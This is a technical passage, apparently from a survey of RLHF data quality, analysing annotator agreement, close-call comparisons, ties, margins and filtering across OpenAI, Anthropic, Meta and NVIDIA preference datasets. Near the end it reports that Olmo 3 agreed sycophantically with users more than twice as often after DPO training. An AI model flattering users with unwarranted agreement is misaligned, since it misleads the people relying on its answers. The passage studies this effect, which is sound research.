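Stiennon and colleagues give no figures for the size of the effect. They also kept only high-confidence labels in the validation set they used to choose between reward models. If they evaluated the filtering experiments on that set, the result shows that low-confidence labels helped the model on clear pairs, but it is weak evidence of the model's accuracy on close ones.

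### Anthropic's lighter supervision

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's annotators held open-ended conversations with language models and chose between two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful response.

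About 80% of Anthropic's data came from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and most of the rest came from Upwork. The researchers reviewed roughly 20 of the most prolific workers, mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge responses well. They did not select workers for agreement, and they largely let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that a large, diverse dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

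Anthropic also handled close calls differently from OpenAI, which had found it better to keep low-confidence labels. Anthropic told annotators to choose a button near the middle of the scale when two responses were equally good or bad, then excluded every comparison with the weakest grade of preference. It didn't report whether excluding them helped.

### What the 63% figure compares

Bai and colleagues report average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic researchers and annotators, rather than among annotators. The figure comes from about 320 test examples. The researchers suspected that these were unusually difficult, because their reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

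If the researchers were always right, 63% agreement would mean that 37% of the annotators' labels were wrong. If the researchers and annotators made errors independently and at the same rate, about 25% of the annotators' labels would be wrong. The 63% figure doesn't compare annotators with each other, so it can't show how much of the disagreement arose because annotators were inconsistent and how much because they had a different idea of a good response than the researchers did.

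Bai and colleagues call the figure poor compared with OpenAI's results for summaries and for InstructGPT. The closest equivalents in the summary data are the 77% agreement between annotators and researchers on one subset and the estimated 73% across the training data. The InstructGPT figure, about 73%, is for agreement between annotators, and Ouyang and colleagues compare it with the 73% agreement between OpenAI's researchers.

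In every comparison behind the 63% figure, one of the two people was an Anthropic researcher, and the test set contained harmlessness data as well as helpfulness data. Banerjee and colleagues have since cited the figure as inter-annotator agreement on helpfulness data, which changes its meaning.

Two of the paper's authors did their own check and agreed on 80% of 50 chat comparisons and 60% of 50 summary comparisons, whereas agreement in the older datasets was higher on summaries. The margins of error are 11 and 14 points, respectively, but the result is a reason not to assume that chat responses are always harder to judge than summaries.

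### Why agreement was lower at Anthropic

Lighter supervision probably contributed to the lower agreement. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset on response safety, agreement in quality checks rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months of closer supervision and revised criteria. But much of the early disagreement was about what counted as harmless, which clearer criteria can settle more easily than a choice between responses of nearly equal quality.

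OpenAI's annotators compared short summaries of existing posts, while Anthropic's compared chat replies to requests they had written themselves, on any subject. Anthropic's annotators therefore knew what they wanted from a reply, but a researcher reading the conversation later has to infer it.

Anthropic also tried having annotators review each other's conversations. Choosing between responses became harder as conversations became more sophisticated, so annotators who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Selecting annotators by those scores would have penalized them for choosing hard topics. The researchers also kept replacing the models, which made it hard to maintain a fixed set of reference answers.

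Despite the low agreement, the labels contained a consistent signal. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness data and tested it on comparisons it had not seen. Annotators chose the higher-scoring response about as often as the Bradley–Terry formula predicted from the gap in scores, and their choices approached 50–50 as the gap shrank. This fits the gradual decline that the random-error model predicts, although two responses can also receive similar scores because the reward model failed to detect a difference that people would notice.

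The test also used the annotators' choices as the standard, so it couldn't detect errors they shared. Bai and colleagues told annotators to reward honest responses, but the annotators often preferred ones with broken web links.

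## Ranking four to nine responses at once: InstructGPT

In OpenAI's summary project and Anthropic's chat project, each judgment produced one label. For InstructGPT, OpenAI wanted to collect comparisons faster, so its contractors ranked four to nine responses at once. Ranking nine responses produced 36 labeled pairs. However, the responses in many of those pairs are close in quality, and misjudging one response can make several labels wrong.

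### How the contractors ranked responses

Ouyang and colleagues had contractors evaluate each response separately, rating its overall quality from 1 to 7 and answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether it gave harmful advice. The contractors then sorted all the responses from best to worst on a single screen. The ranking can record differences that the ratings miss, since nine responses can't all have different ratings on a seven-point scale.

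Contractors could also give two responses the same rank, and OpenAI encouraged this when the responses seemed similar in quality. The researchers dropped tied pairs before training the reward model, so the more freely a contractor used ties, the fewer close calls remained in the training data.

### Training on all the pairs together

When the researchers shuffled the pairs from every prompt into one dataset, the reward model overfit after a single pass, fitting its training pairs too closely and predicting new ones less well. They attributed this to the correlation between pairs from the same ranking. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so a single pass updates the model on the same text up to eight times. The model can then start to memorize which responses were preferred instead of learning what makes a response good.

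Their solution was to treat all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example. In the notation used earlier, the loss for one prompt with $K$ responses is

$$-\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)$$

Suppose a contractor ranks five responses from A to E and the model initially gives them equal scores. A wins all four of its pairs, so all four push its score up. C wins two pairs and loses two, so the pushes cancel. The loss pushes the five scores in the proportions 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, so a single update moves them toward the contractor's order.

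This method doesn't correct wrong labels, but Ouyang and colleagues report that it stopped the overfitting and made the reward model much more accurate on new comparisons. It also saved computation, because the model processed each response only once per ranking. Dividing by the number of pairs gives every prompt the same total weight, so a pair from a ranking of four counts six times as much as a pair from a ranking of nine.

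### Agreement among contractors

The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% ± 1.5% of the time. OpenAI also hired a separate group who produced no training data, and they agreed 77.3% ± 1.3% of the time.

Surprisingly, the group OpenAI had not screened had the higher agreement. The training contractors had passed a test that compared their rankings of responses with the researchers' own, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement. The other group came from the same vendors but took no test. The 4.7-point gap is too large to be due to chance if the margins of error are accurate.

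The two groups may have judged different kinds of pairs, so their agreement rates don't show that screening lowered agreement. The unscreened group evaluated finished models, including GPT-3 and InstructGPT, whose answers often differed greatly in quality. Most training comparisons were between outputs of models trained only on demonstrations, and those outputs were probably more alike. The instructions also differed, since contractors were to put helpfulness first when labeling training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

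Another experiment tested whether the reward model had learned the habits of particular people. The researchers split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% ± 0.4% of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% ± 0.9% of those made by contractors in the remaining group. The small drop suggests that the models mostly learned what the contractors had in common, which could include biases as well as standards.

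### How one average hides the close calls

Ouyang and colleagues give a single agreement rate for each group, which combines neighboring responses in a ranking with responses at opposite ends. An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose five responses have true scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 under the Bradley–Terry model, and two annotators judge every pair. The earlier formula for agreement at a given score gap produces these figures:

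| Score gap | Number of pairs | Expected agreement | Expected share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 61% | 27% |
| 2 | 3 | 79% | 12% |
| 3 | 2 | 91% | 5% |
| 4 | 1 | 96% | 2% |
| All pairs | 10 | 76% | 15% |

Average agreement is about 76%, but agreement on the four neighboring pairs is only about 61%. Those pairs are 40% of the data and account for about 70% of the wrong labels. If the gaps between neighboring responses were 0.88 instead of 1, average agreement would be 73%, about the rate for the training contractors, and agreement on neighboring pairs would be 59%.

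Longer rankings can make the problem worse. If nine responses are evenly spaced over the same range from 0 to 4, neighbors are only half a point apart and agreement on them falls to 53%, barely better than chance. The average over all 36 pairs drops by only five points, to 71%, so a small drop in the average can accompany a much larger loss of reliability among the closest pairs.

The example treats each pair as a separate judgment. In a real ranking, each annotator's choices must be consistent, because someone who places A above B and B above C has also placed A above C. Five responses form ten pairs, and separate judgments of those pairs can come out in 1,024 ways, but only 120 of those are rankings without ties.

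This consistency need not change the expected agreement. Suppose each annotator forms one impression of each response, with some random error, and sorts the responses by those impressions. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, which underlies the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of ranking one response above another is the same as in a separate comparison. The figures in the table then still hold on average, but wrongly ordered pairs tend to occur together.

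### Less reading, but shared errors

Ranking saves reading time. An annotator ranking nine responses reads each one once, but judging all 36 pairs separately would mean reading 72 responses, counting repeats. Reading can take up most of the annotation time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long responses, and only 9% longer (455 seconds) when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked.

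A study of translation suggests that the saving has a limit. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) showed professional translators one to four Japanese translations of the same English source. The translators marked errors and scored each translation from 0 to 100.

| Translations shown together | Time per translated segment | Average difference between two translators' scores |
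|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 seconds | 20.0 points |
| 2 | 55.4 seconds | 19.0 points |
| 3 | 53.7 seconds | 17.0 points |
| 4 | 59.3 seconds | 19.0 points |

Most of the saving came from showing two translations instead of one. Showing three reduced disagreement further, but with four the translators were slower and agreed less. Zouhar and colleagues asked them how many they could handle at once, and the six answers ranged from two to four. These translators scored outputs instead of ranking them, and short chatbot answers may be easier to compare than translated documents. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that annotators rank nine responses as carefully as they would make 36 separate comparisons.

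A ranking also contains less information than the number of pairs suggests. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, fewer than the 524,288 possible outcomes of 19 independent A-or-B choices. The 36 pairwise labels from one ranking therefore contain no more information than 19 independent labels.

Labels from the same ranking also share errors. If a contractor misses an invented fact in the worst of nine responses and ranks it first, all eight pairs containing that response are wrong. Eight contractors judging those pairs separately would be unlikely to all make the same mistake. A second contractor's ranking can help average out this error, which more pairs from the same ranking can't do. Shared errors make agreement figures less certain, because 36 pairs from one ranking provide less evidence than 36 pairs from different prompts. If Ouyang and colleagues treated all pairs as independent,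 their margins of error are too narrow.

### Do comparisons produce more agreement than ratings?

Project designers often prefer comparisons to ratings because annotators use rating scales differently. One person's 5 may be another's 6, even if both would order the responses the same way. But the evidence that comparisons produce more agreement is mixed.

Dsouza and Kovatchev found little difference in agreement between direct comparisons and separate ratings when the same graduate students used both on the same chat responses. In direct comparisons, two students gave the same answer (A, B or no preference) 59% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.40. When the researchers derived preferences from the separate ratings, agreement was 54% and kappa was 0.38.

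Experts agreed more when comparing paintings than when rating them in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, where 15 experts judged Chinese paintings in both formats. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking of 50 paintings and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and comparisons scored higher in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and aesthetic quality.

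The two results are compatible because the students' figure is for individual choices, while each expert's ranking of the paintings combined 612 comparisons. Each painting appeared in about 24 of them, so random errors could partly cancel out. The same expert gave each painting only one rating on a given quality, from 1 to 5, which left many paintings tied. The researchers report that comparisons kept their advantage when the number of judgments was equal, so averaging isn't the whole explanation. Experts judging paintings may also differ from students judging chat responses.

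*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found higher agreement for comparisons than for ratings in a test with eight participants. Comparisons were not significantly faster, perhaps because judging a caption took only about 10 seconds, much of it spent reading.

### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Ratings and direct comparisons often favored different responses in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. The researchers generated the responses with Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and recruited 26 workers on Mechanical Turk. Thirteen rated each response on its own from 1 to 7, and the other thirteen compared responses in pairs and could call them equal. Four workers judged each item.

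To measure agreement on comparisons, the researchers checked the fourth worker's choice against the majority of the other three, giving full credit for a match and half credit when only one side had chosen "equal." Agreement was 62.7%, but the half credit makes this figure look better than it is. Guessing would score at least 50% under this rule, and about 55% if workers chose "equal" on 31% of pairs, as the majority did. After correcting for chance, agreement is only about 0.18 on the scale used for kappa, compared with the earlier estimate of about 0.46 for InstructGPT.

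The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of pairs, mostly because of ties. Even when both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time.

Many of these contradictions may involve responses of nearly equal quality. The two responses' ratings in a contradiction differed by an average of 1.28 points. That is only slightly more than the 1.08 points by which one worker's rating of a single response typically differed from the average of three others. Random error in the ratings could therefore easily reverse the order.

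Different people rated and compared the responses, so differences between the two groups could also explain some of the contradictions. Dsouza and Kovatchev avoided this problem by having the same students use both formats. A student's ratings and comparisons implied the same preference 60% of the time and opposite preferences 12% of the time. Changing the format therefore led students to contradict themselves, but less often than two students comparing the same pair contradicted each other (19%).

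The format can also affect which trained model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo because they had too few human labels. Each reward model then chose the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B, and human judges compared the chosen answers with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The judges preferred the comparison-trained model's choices 45.1% of the time, the rating-trained model's choices 39.2% of the time, and randomly chosen Alpaca answers 33.9% of the time.

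When human judges rated the answers individually instead, the comparison-trained model lost its advantage. It improved on random choice by 4.3 percentage points, and the rating-trained model improved by 5. A team that both trains and tests its model with comparisons may therefore overestimate how much better comparisons work than ratings.

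## Four grades of preference strength: Llama 2

Meta asked annotators to pick the better of two responses and grade how much better it was, then used the labels to train Llama 2, a family of openly released language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 1.4 million comparisons and reports how well a reward model predicted the annotators' choices at each grade. This breakdown shows the results for close calls, which a single average would hide.

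### How Meta collected the labels

Each annotator wrote a prompt and received two responses from different variants of the model, generated at varying temperatures to make them more diverse. The annotator had to choose one, with no option for a tie, and then grade the preference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure".

Meta chose pairwise comparisons over other formats mainly to cover more varied prompts. InstructGPT's contractors could produce 36 comparisons from one prompt by ranking nine responses, whereas each of Meta's came from a different prompt or conversation turn. Annotators labeled helpfulness and safety separately, under different instructions, and Meta trained a reward model for each. Meta collected the labels in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356.

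### Accuracy at each grade

Touvron and colleagues held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the annotator's chosen response higher.

| Annotator's grade | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
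| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Accuracy falls with each lower grade, and at the lowest both models do little better than chance. The low overall averages also imply that close comparisons were common. An average of 63.2% is possible only if at least a third of the helpfulness test pairs had one of the two lowest grades. By the same calculation, more than half of the safety pairs did.

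The safety model's 94.3% probably comes largely from pairs in which only one response was safe. These made up 18% of the safety data, and the model matched the annotators on about 94% of them. It matched them on only 57% of pairs when both responses were safe and 60% when both were unsafe. Meta had also removed every pair in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, so the remaining labels on pairs with one safe response were bound to look consistent.

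### Noisy labels or a weak model

Low accuracy doesn't prove that the labels are wrong. If the reward model picks the truly better response with probability $q$, the annotator picks it with probability $a$, and their errors are independent, they match with probability

$$qa + (1-q)(1-a)$$

The bottom helpfulness figure of 54.7% could result entirely from the model's errors or entirely from wrong labels. The next table shows the share of wrong helpfulness labels under two assumptions about the model.

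| Annotator's grade | Wrong labels if the model is perfect | Wrong labels if the model and annotators are equally accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 19% | 11% |
| Better | 33% | 20% |
| Slightly better | 39% | 27% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 45% | 35% |

The real error rates could be lower than either column if the model is less accurate than the annotators. They could also be higher, because the model learned from the same pool of annotators and probably shares some of their biases.

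At least some of the errors come from the models. The safety model matched only 64.6% of the "significantly better" labels on the helpfulness pairs, 16 points fewer than the helpfulness model. Accuracy was also still rising as Meta added data and used larger models, which couldn't happen if label noise were the only limit.

Having a second annotator judge the same pairs would separate the two causes. Touvron and colleagues write that human agreement was higher on more distinct pairs but give no agreement rate for any grade. The accuracy figures are therefore only indirect evidence that labels are noisier when the responses are close in quality.

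### Agreement when comparing finished models

Touvron and colleagues report agreement from their evaluation of finished models. Three annotators compared each pair of answers, one from Llama 2-Chat and one from another model, on a seven-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC2, a weighted coefficient that gives partial credit for nearby ratings.

AC2 ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, depending on which models the annotators compared. It was near the bottom of that range when the models had similar win rates, as when the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%. It was near the top when one model was clearly better, as when the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat beat the older open model Falcon-40B more than 75% of the time.

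One would expect this pattern if annotators disagree more on close calls, but similar win rates don't mean that individual answers were similar. Two models with different strengths can each win many comparisons by a wide margin, and more than two-thirds of the comparisons between Llama and ChatGPT had a winner.

The statistic may also exaggerate the difference, because Gwet's method estimates less chance agreement when one answer is more common. With only two options, for example, 70% raw agreement gives an AC of 0.40 if annotators choose each model half the time, but 0.52 if they choose one model 75% of the time. Without the raw agreement figures, readers can't tell how much of the rise from 0.37 to 0.55 reflects better agreement.

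### Why later batches contained more close calls

As collection went on, the share of "negligibly better / unsure" labels rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" labels fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to their training cycle, in which each week's labels helped train a better reward model, which helped train a better chat model. Annotators then found it harder to choose between two good answers from the improved model. Each new version of Llama 2-Chat needed fresh labels on its own outputs, so Meta couldn't avoid the problem by reusing older, clearer comparisons.

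Better responses may not be the only reason the share of close calls rose. Average response length grew from 159 tokens (words or word fragments) in the first batch to 259 in the last, and longer responses take more effort to compare. Meta also kept adding annotators, who may have used the grades differently. The share rose even though Meta asked for harder prompts over time and included responses from the previous version of the model, both of which could have made differences easier to see.

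This drift makes a reward model look worse even if its accuracy at each grade stays the same. Suppose the four grades, from strongest to weakest, make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of an early batch, and 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of a later one. Given the helpfulness model's accuracy at each grade, its overall accuracy would fall from 70% to 62%.

The training data probably contained a larger share of close calls than the test data. The last three batches supplied 45% of all comparisons but only about a fifth of the test examples, because Meta held out the same number from each batch.

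### Putting the grade into the loss

OpenAI and Anthropic had reduced graded comparisons to a winner and a loser before training. Meta instead added a margin $m$ to the reward model's loss:

$$-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l-m)$$

The margin increases with the strength of the annotator's preference. Touvron and colleagues tried small margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, from the strongest grade to the weakest) and large ones (3, 2, 1 and 0).

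If the model already scores the preferred response 2 points higher, the loss without a margin is only 0.13, and the pair has little further influence on training. With a margin of 3, the loss is 1.31 and the gradient widening the gap is about six times as large. A "negligibly better" pair has a margin of 0, so its loss doesn't change. The margin gives clear preferences more influence without removing close pairs from the training data.

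| Loss | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margin | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margin | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Compared with no margin, the large margin raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the clearest pairs and lowered it by 0.2 points on the closest. Touvron and colleagues give no uncertainty estimates. Even on 5,000 pairs, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the drop on the closest pairs may be due to chance.

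The margin also pushed scores toward two extremes. Touvron and colleagues warn that this could affect later reinforcement learning, which can be sensitive to how the scores are distributed.

Other researchers have found small gains or none. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 grade pairs from Anthropic's data on a similar four-grade scale. Adding a margin raised accuracy by 1.3 points on the pairs GPT-4 had graded and by 0.9 points on Anthropic's full test set. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports a slight improvement on ambiguous pairs.

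Wang and colleagues found no overall gain from adding a margin based on the human grades in HelpSteer2-Preference. Their reward models scored 91.5 on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, with or without the margin. Multiplying each pair's loss by its preference strength raised the score to 92.7, so the grades did contain useful information. Lambert notes that training on preference strength has not become standard practice.

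### Do distinct pairs matter most?

Touvron and colleagues were not very concerned about low accuracy on close calls. They write that "accuracy on more distinct responses matters the most" for improving Llama 2-Chat, but report no experiment that tests this.

The obvious rationale for this claim is that little quality is lost when a reward model picks the worse of two nearly equal responses, while the same mistake on a distinct pair can reward a bad answer. A rough calculation partly supports this. If Meta's large margins (3, 2, 1 and 0) are the true differences in quality and the annotators were always right, the helpfulness model's error rates give an average loss per pair of 0.58 points for "significantly better", 0.65 for "better", 0.39 for "slightly better" and nothing for the lowest grade. On these assumptions, Meta was right to worry little about its closest pairs, but the two middle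 grades still matter a good deal.

How often each kind of pair occurs also matters. In one stage of training, Meta generated several answers to each prompt, used the reward model to choose the best, and trained the chat model on it. With the poor answers ruled out, the best few are often close in quality. As the chat model improves and produces fewer bad answers, more of the remaining gains depend on choosing among these close answers.

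*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model may learn little from a pair of clearly different responses if it already separates them as much as it should. The researchers therefore subtracted the model's current score gap from the gap given by a separate reward model, and selected the pairs with the largest remainder. Training on the top 40% by this measure worked better than training on the top 40% by either gap alone.

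A pair with a large score gap can also be mislabeled. In one of their examples, the reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model favored the correct answer by 5.5 points. But a reward model labeled these pairs, so the results may not apply to human grades.

Discarding too many close pairs can hurt performance. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a method that scores responses against a list of criteria and trains on the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one criterion. When the researchers discarded the closest 90% of pairs, performance fell sharply on both benchmarks. They concluded that some harder pairs are useful, but having only a tenth of the data could explain the drop by itself. Training on a random tenth would have helped test this.

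How the responses differ also matters. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) tested DPO on mathematics with every combination of correct and incorrect answers as the preferred and rejected responses. The best and worst combinations were only 1.1 points apart, and even training on pairs of two incorrect answers improved the starting model. A pair that seems nearly equal when judged only by its final answers can therefore still be useful for training, because the reasoning differs.

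### What later developers do with weak preferences

For Llama 3, annotators still used four grades, with "marginally better" as the lowest, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). But Meta trained its reward model and ran DPO only on pairs graded "significantly better" or "better". It also dropped the margin because the benefit shrank as the dataset grew. Filtering may have contributed to that decline, since the margin depended on the grade and only the two strongest grades remained.

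Annotators could also edit the preferred response to improve it, which produced a ranking of three responses. If the edit fixed a real fault, even a pair of similar responses could provide a clear contrast between the edited version and the rejected one. Meta doesn't report how many pairs it discarded or how the model would have performed with them, so its decision is evidence of what a large developer found practical, but not of how useful the weak preferences were.

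*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports that annotators' preferences differed on about 20–30% of the data, usually for subjective, difficult or obscure prompts. To address this, Apple trained an extra reward model to predict how consistent the judgments on a prompt would be. It then selected the prompts with the highest predicted consistency from each group of similar prompts for reinforcement learning. Overall user satisfaction rose by 1.3–2.0% compared with an older set of prompts, but the two sets may have differed in other ways. Favoring consistent prompts could also leave the model with less training on subjective questions.

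*Olmo 3* (2025), which introduces an open model, reports the same drift that Meta saw, but in data labeled by a language model. The models writing the responses had all become so good that the preferred and rejected responses no longer differed enough for DPO to work well. The developers deliberately made the rejected responses worse, and the new pairs trained better models than the older data.

About half of Olmo 3's preference pairs need no judge. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. The larger model usually writes the better response, so the labels should contain few mistakes about overall quality.

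But the two models differ in more than quality, and DPO can teach those other differences too. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often as before. The rate was lower when the researchers used only the pairs that GPT had judged. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) also found consistently low performance when other pairs of models wrote the responses. A strong contrast between two responses makes the better one easier to label correctly, but doesn't guarantee that the model learns what makes it better.

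## How ties and filtering change the reported figure: MT-Bench, HelpSteer and expert graders

Meta published no agreement rates for its four grades of preference. Researchers who do publish them differ in how they treat ties and in which labels they discard before calculating the rate. These choices can change the rate by more than 20 percentage points even if annotators judge the same way, so most published rates can't be compared directly.

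### MT-Bench with and without ties

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested whether GPT-4 could stand in for human judges. Their MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and they collected answers from six models ranging from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students whom the researchers count as experts, cast about 3,000 votes. They could choose A, B or a tie, but the researchers asked them to use the tie button sparingly. They could also skip up to five questions if they weren't confident.

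| Who is compared | Ties counted as a third answer | Ties removed |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, first question | 63% | 81% |
| Two people, follow-up question | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4 and a person, first question | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 and a person, follow-up question | 66% | 85% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

The paper's abstract gives agreement of "over 80%" for both people and GPT-4, which is the figure without ties.

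Chance agreement accounts for part of the increase. But kappa also rises on the first question, from about 0.43 to 0.62 if people chose A and B equally often, so the remaining pairs must have been easier to judge.

Removing ties cut the published count of first-question comparisons from 721 to 479. If each comparison is a pair of votes, both people chose a tie in about 65 of the 242 removed, and one person chose a tie while the other named a winner in the remaining 175 or so. Removing these mixed cases eliminated about two-thirds of all the disagreements on the first question.

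An invented example shows how strongly this favors clear pairs. Suppose half the pairs are equal and the other half have a score gap of 3. If annotators follow Rao and Kupper's model with a threshold of 1, they call a tie on 46% of the equal pairs and 10% of the clear ones.

| Treatment of ties | Agreement on equal pairs | Agreement on clear pairs | Agreement overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties count as a third answer | 36% | 79% | 57% |
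| Annotators must choose A or B | 50% | 91% | 70% |
| Researchers remove pairs with a tie | 50% | 96% | 84% |

The last calculation keeps a pair only if neither annotator chose a tie, which happens for 29% of the equal pairs and 81% of the clear ones. This reduces equal pairs from half of the data to about a quarter, but it doesn't make the annotators any better at judging close calls.

Even without ties, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from about 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for models far apart. An average over all pairs of models therefore depends on which models the researchers chose. MT-Bench included some very uneven matches, such as GPT-4 against LLaMA-13B, so a test of six equally strong models would probably have produced a lower average.

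Removing ties can also make a weak judge look better than it is. Zheng and colleagues had each model judge every pair twice, once in each order, and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. On votes from the public Chatbot Arena site, GPT-4 agreed with people 64% of the time when ties were included and 87% when they were removed. For Claude-v1, the figures were 53% and 84%. The gap between the judges shrank from 11 points to 3, largely because Claude's 84% covers fewer than half of the votes.

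The human votes in MT-Bench may not have been fully independent of GPT-4's judgments. When people disagreed with GPT-4, the website showed them its reasoning and asked whether it was reasonable. They said it was in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Each person judged at least 20 questions, so some may have started applying GPT-4's standards to later ones.

### How filtering raised agreement in HelpSteer

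NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets show the effect of filtering more clearly, because the researchers reported agreement at several stages. HelpSteer2 contains ratings of individual responses, and HelpSteer2-Preference contains direct comparisons of the same responses on a scale from −3 to +3 with no zero. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 40,000 new comparisons on the same scale. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the unfiltered HelpSteer2 ratings to work out which response each annotator had scored higher.

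All the figures below are quadratic weighted kappas.

| Labels | Stage | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness ratings | First collection | 0.465 |
| | After clearer guidelines, removal of untrusted annotators, and keeping the three closest ratings of up to five | 0.706 |
| | After also dropping cases where the ratings spanned more than 2 points | 0.791 |
| Preferences derived from HelpSteer2 ratings | Unfiltered | 0.389 |
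| HelpSteer2-Preference comparisons | Raw | 0.489 |
| | After keeping the three closest answers and dropping pairs where they spanned more than 2 points | 0.843 |
| | After also dropping pairs with a rounded average of 0 | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference comparisons | After dropping pairs that any annotator called invalid, keeping the three closest answers, and dropping pairs where they spanned more than 2 points | 0.890 |

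Some of the rise from 0.465 to 0.706 in HelpSteer2 probably came from better judgments. Wang and colleagues clarified how to handle awkward cases, such as unclear prompts, and at least two people reviewed each annotation. But they made these changes alongside the filtering and report one combined figure, so we can't tell how much better judgments contributed. Over the whole project, they and their vendor excluded about half of all annotations.

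Keeping only the ratings closest to each other had the most effect where annotators disagreed most. Three annotators first rated each response, and two more joined only if those ratings differed by more than 2 points. Responses had 3.41 annotators on average, which implies that about a fifth needed the extra two. On those responses, the researchers could replace a dissenting rating with one closer to the rest.

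The other attributes improved too, but coherence only reached 0.428. Kappa tends to be low when most answers are the same, and the average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4, so the low figure may not mean that annotators found coherence especially hard to judge.

The filters on HelpSteer2-Preference go further and guarantee that the kept annotators agree on the winner. After the first two filters, the kept answers for a pair span at most 2 points. If those answers disagree about the winner, they must be −1 and +1, because −1 and +2 are 3 points apart. Three such answers average −1/3 or +1/3, which rounds to 0, and Wang and colleagues dropped every pair with a rounded average of 0, or 22% of the pairs. In the 7,118 that remained, kappa is below 1 only because the kept annotators disagreed about how much better the preferred response was.

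Unanimity among the kept annotators doesn't make a label reliable. Suppose five annotators see no difference between two responses and each guesses which is "slightly better". At least three will pick the same response. The filter keeps three matching answers, and the pair enters the training data as a unanimous slight preference. With only three annotators, random guesses would still be unanimous a quarter of the time.

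Filtering may still have made the data better for training. A reward model built on the same 70-billion-parameter base model scored 88.8 on RewardBench when trained on HelpSteer2 and 66.1 when trained on the original HelpSteer. But HelpSteer2 also had stronger responses and more annotators for each one, so the improvement can't all be credited to filtering.

Zhang and colleagues' figure of 0.389 is lower than even the first HelpSteer2 figure, partly because a preference derived from two ratings contains the errors in both. If one annotator rates two responses 3 and 2, and another rates them 2 and 3, the annotators differ by only one point on each response but prefer opposite responses.

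The unfiltered figure also allows a fairer comparison with other datasets. Using the same measure, Zhang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref, in which four annotators compared each pair. The kappas for the two datasets' unfiltered preferences differ by only 0.12, whereas a comparison with HelpSteer2's published 0.791 would make MultiPref look far noisier.

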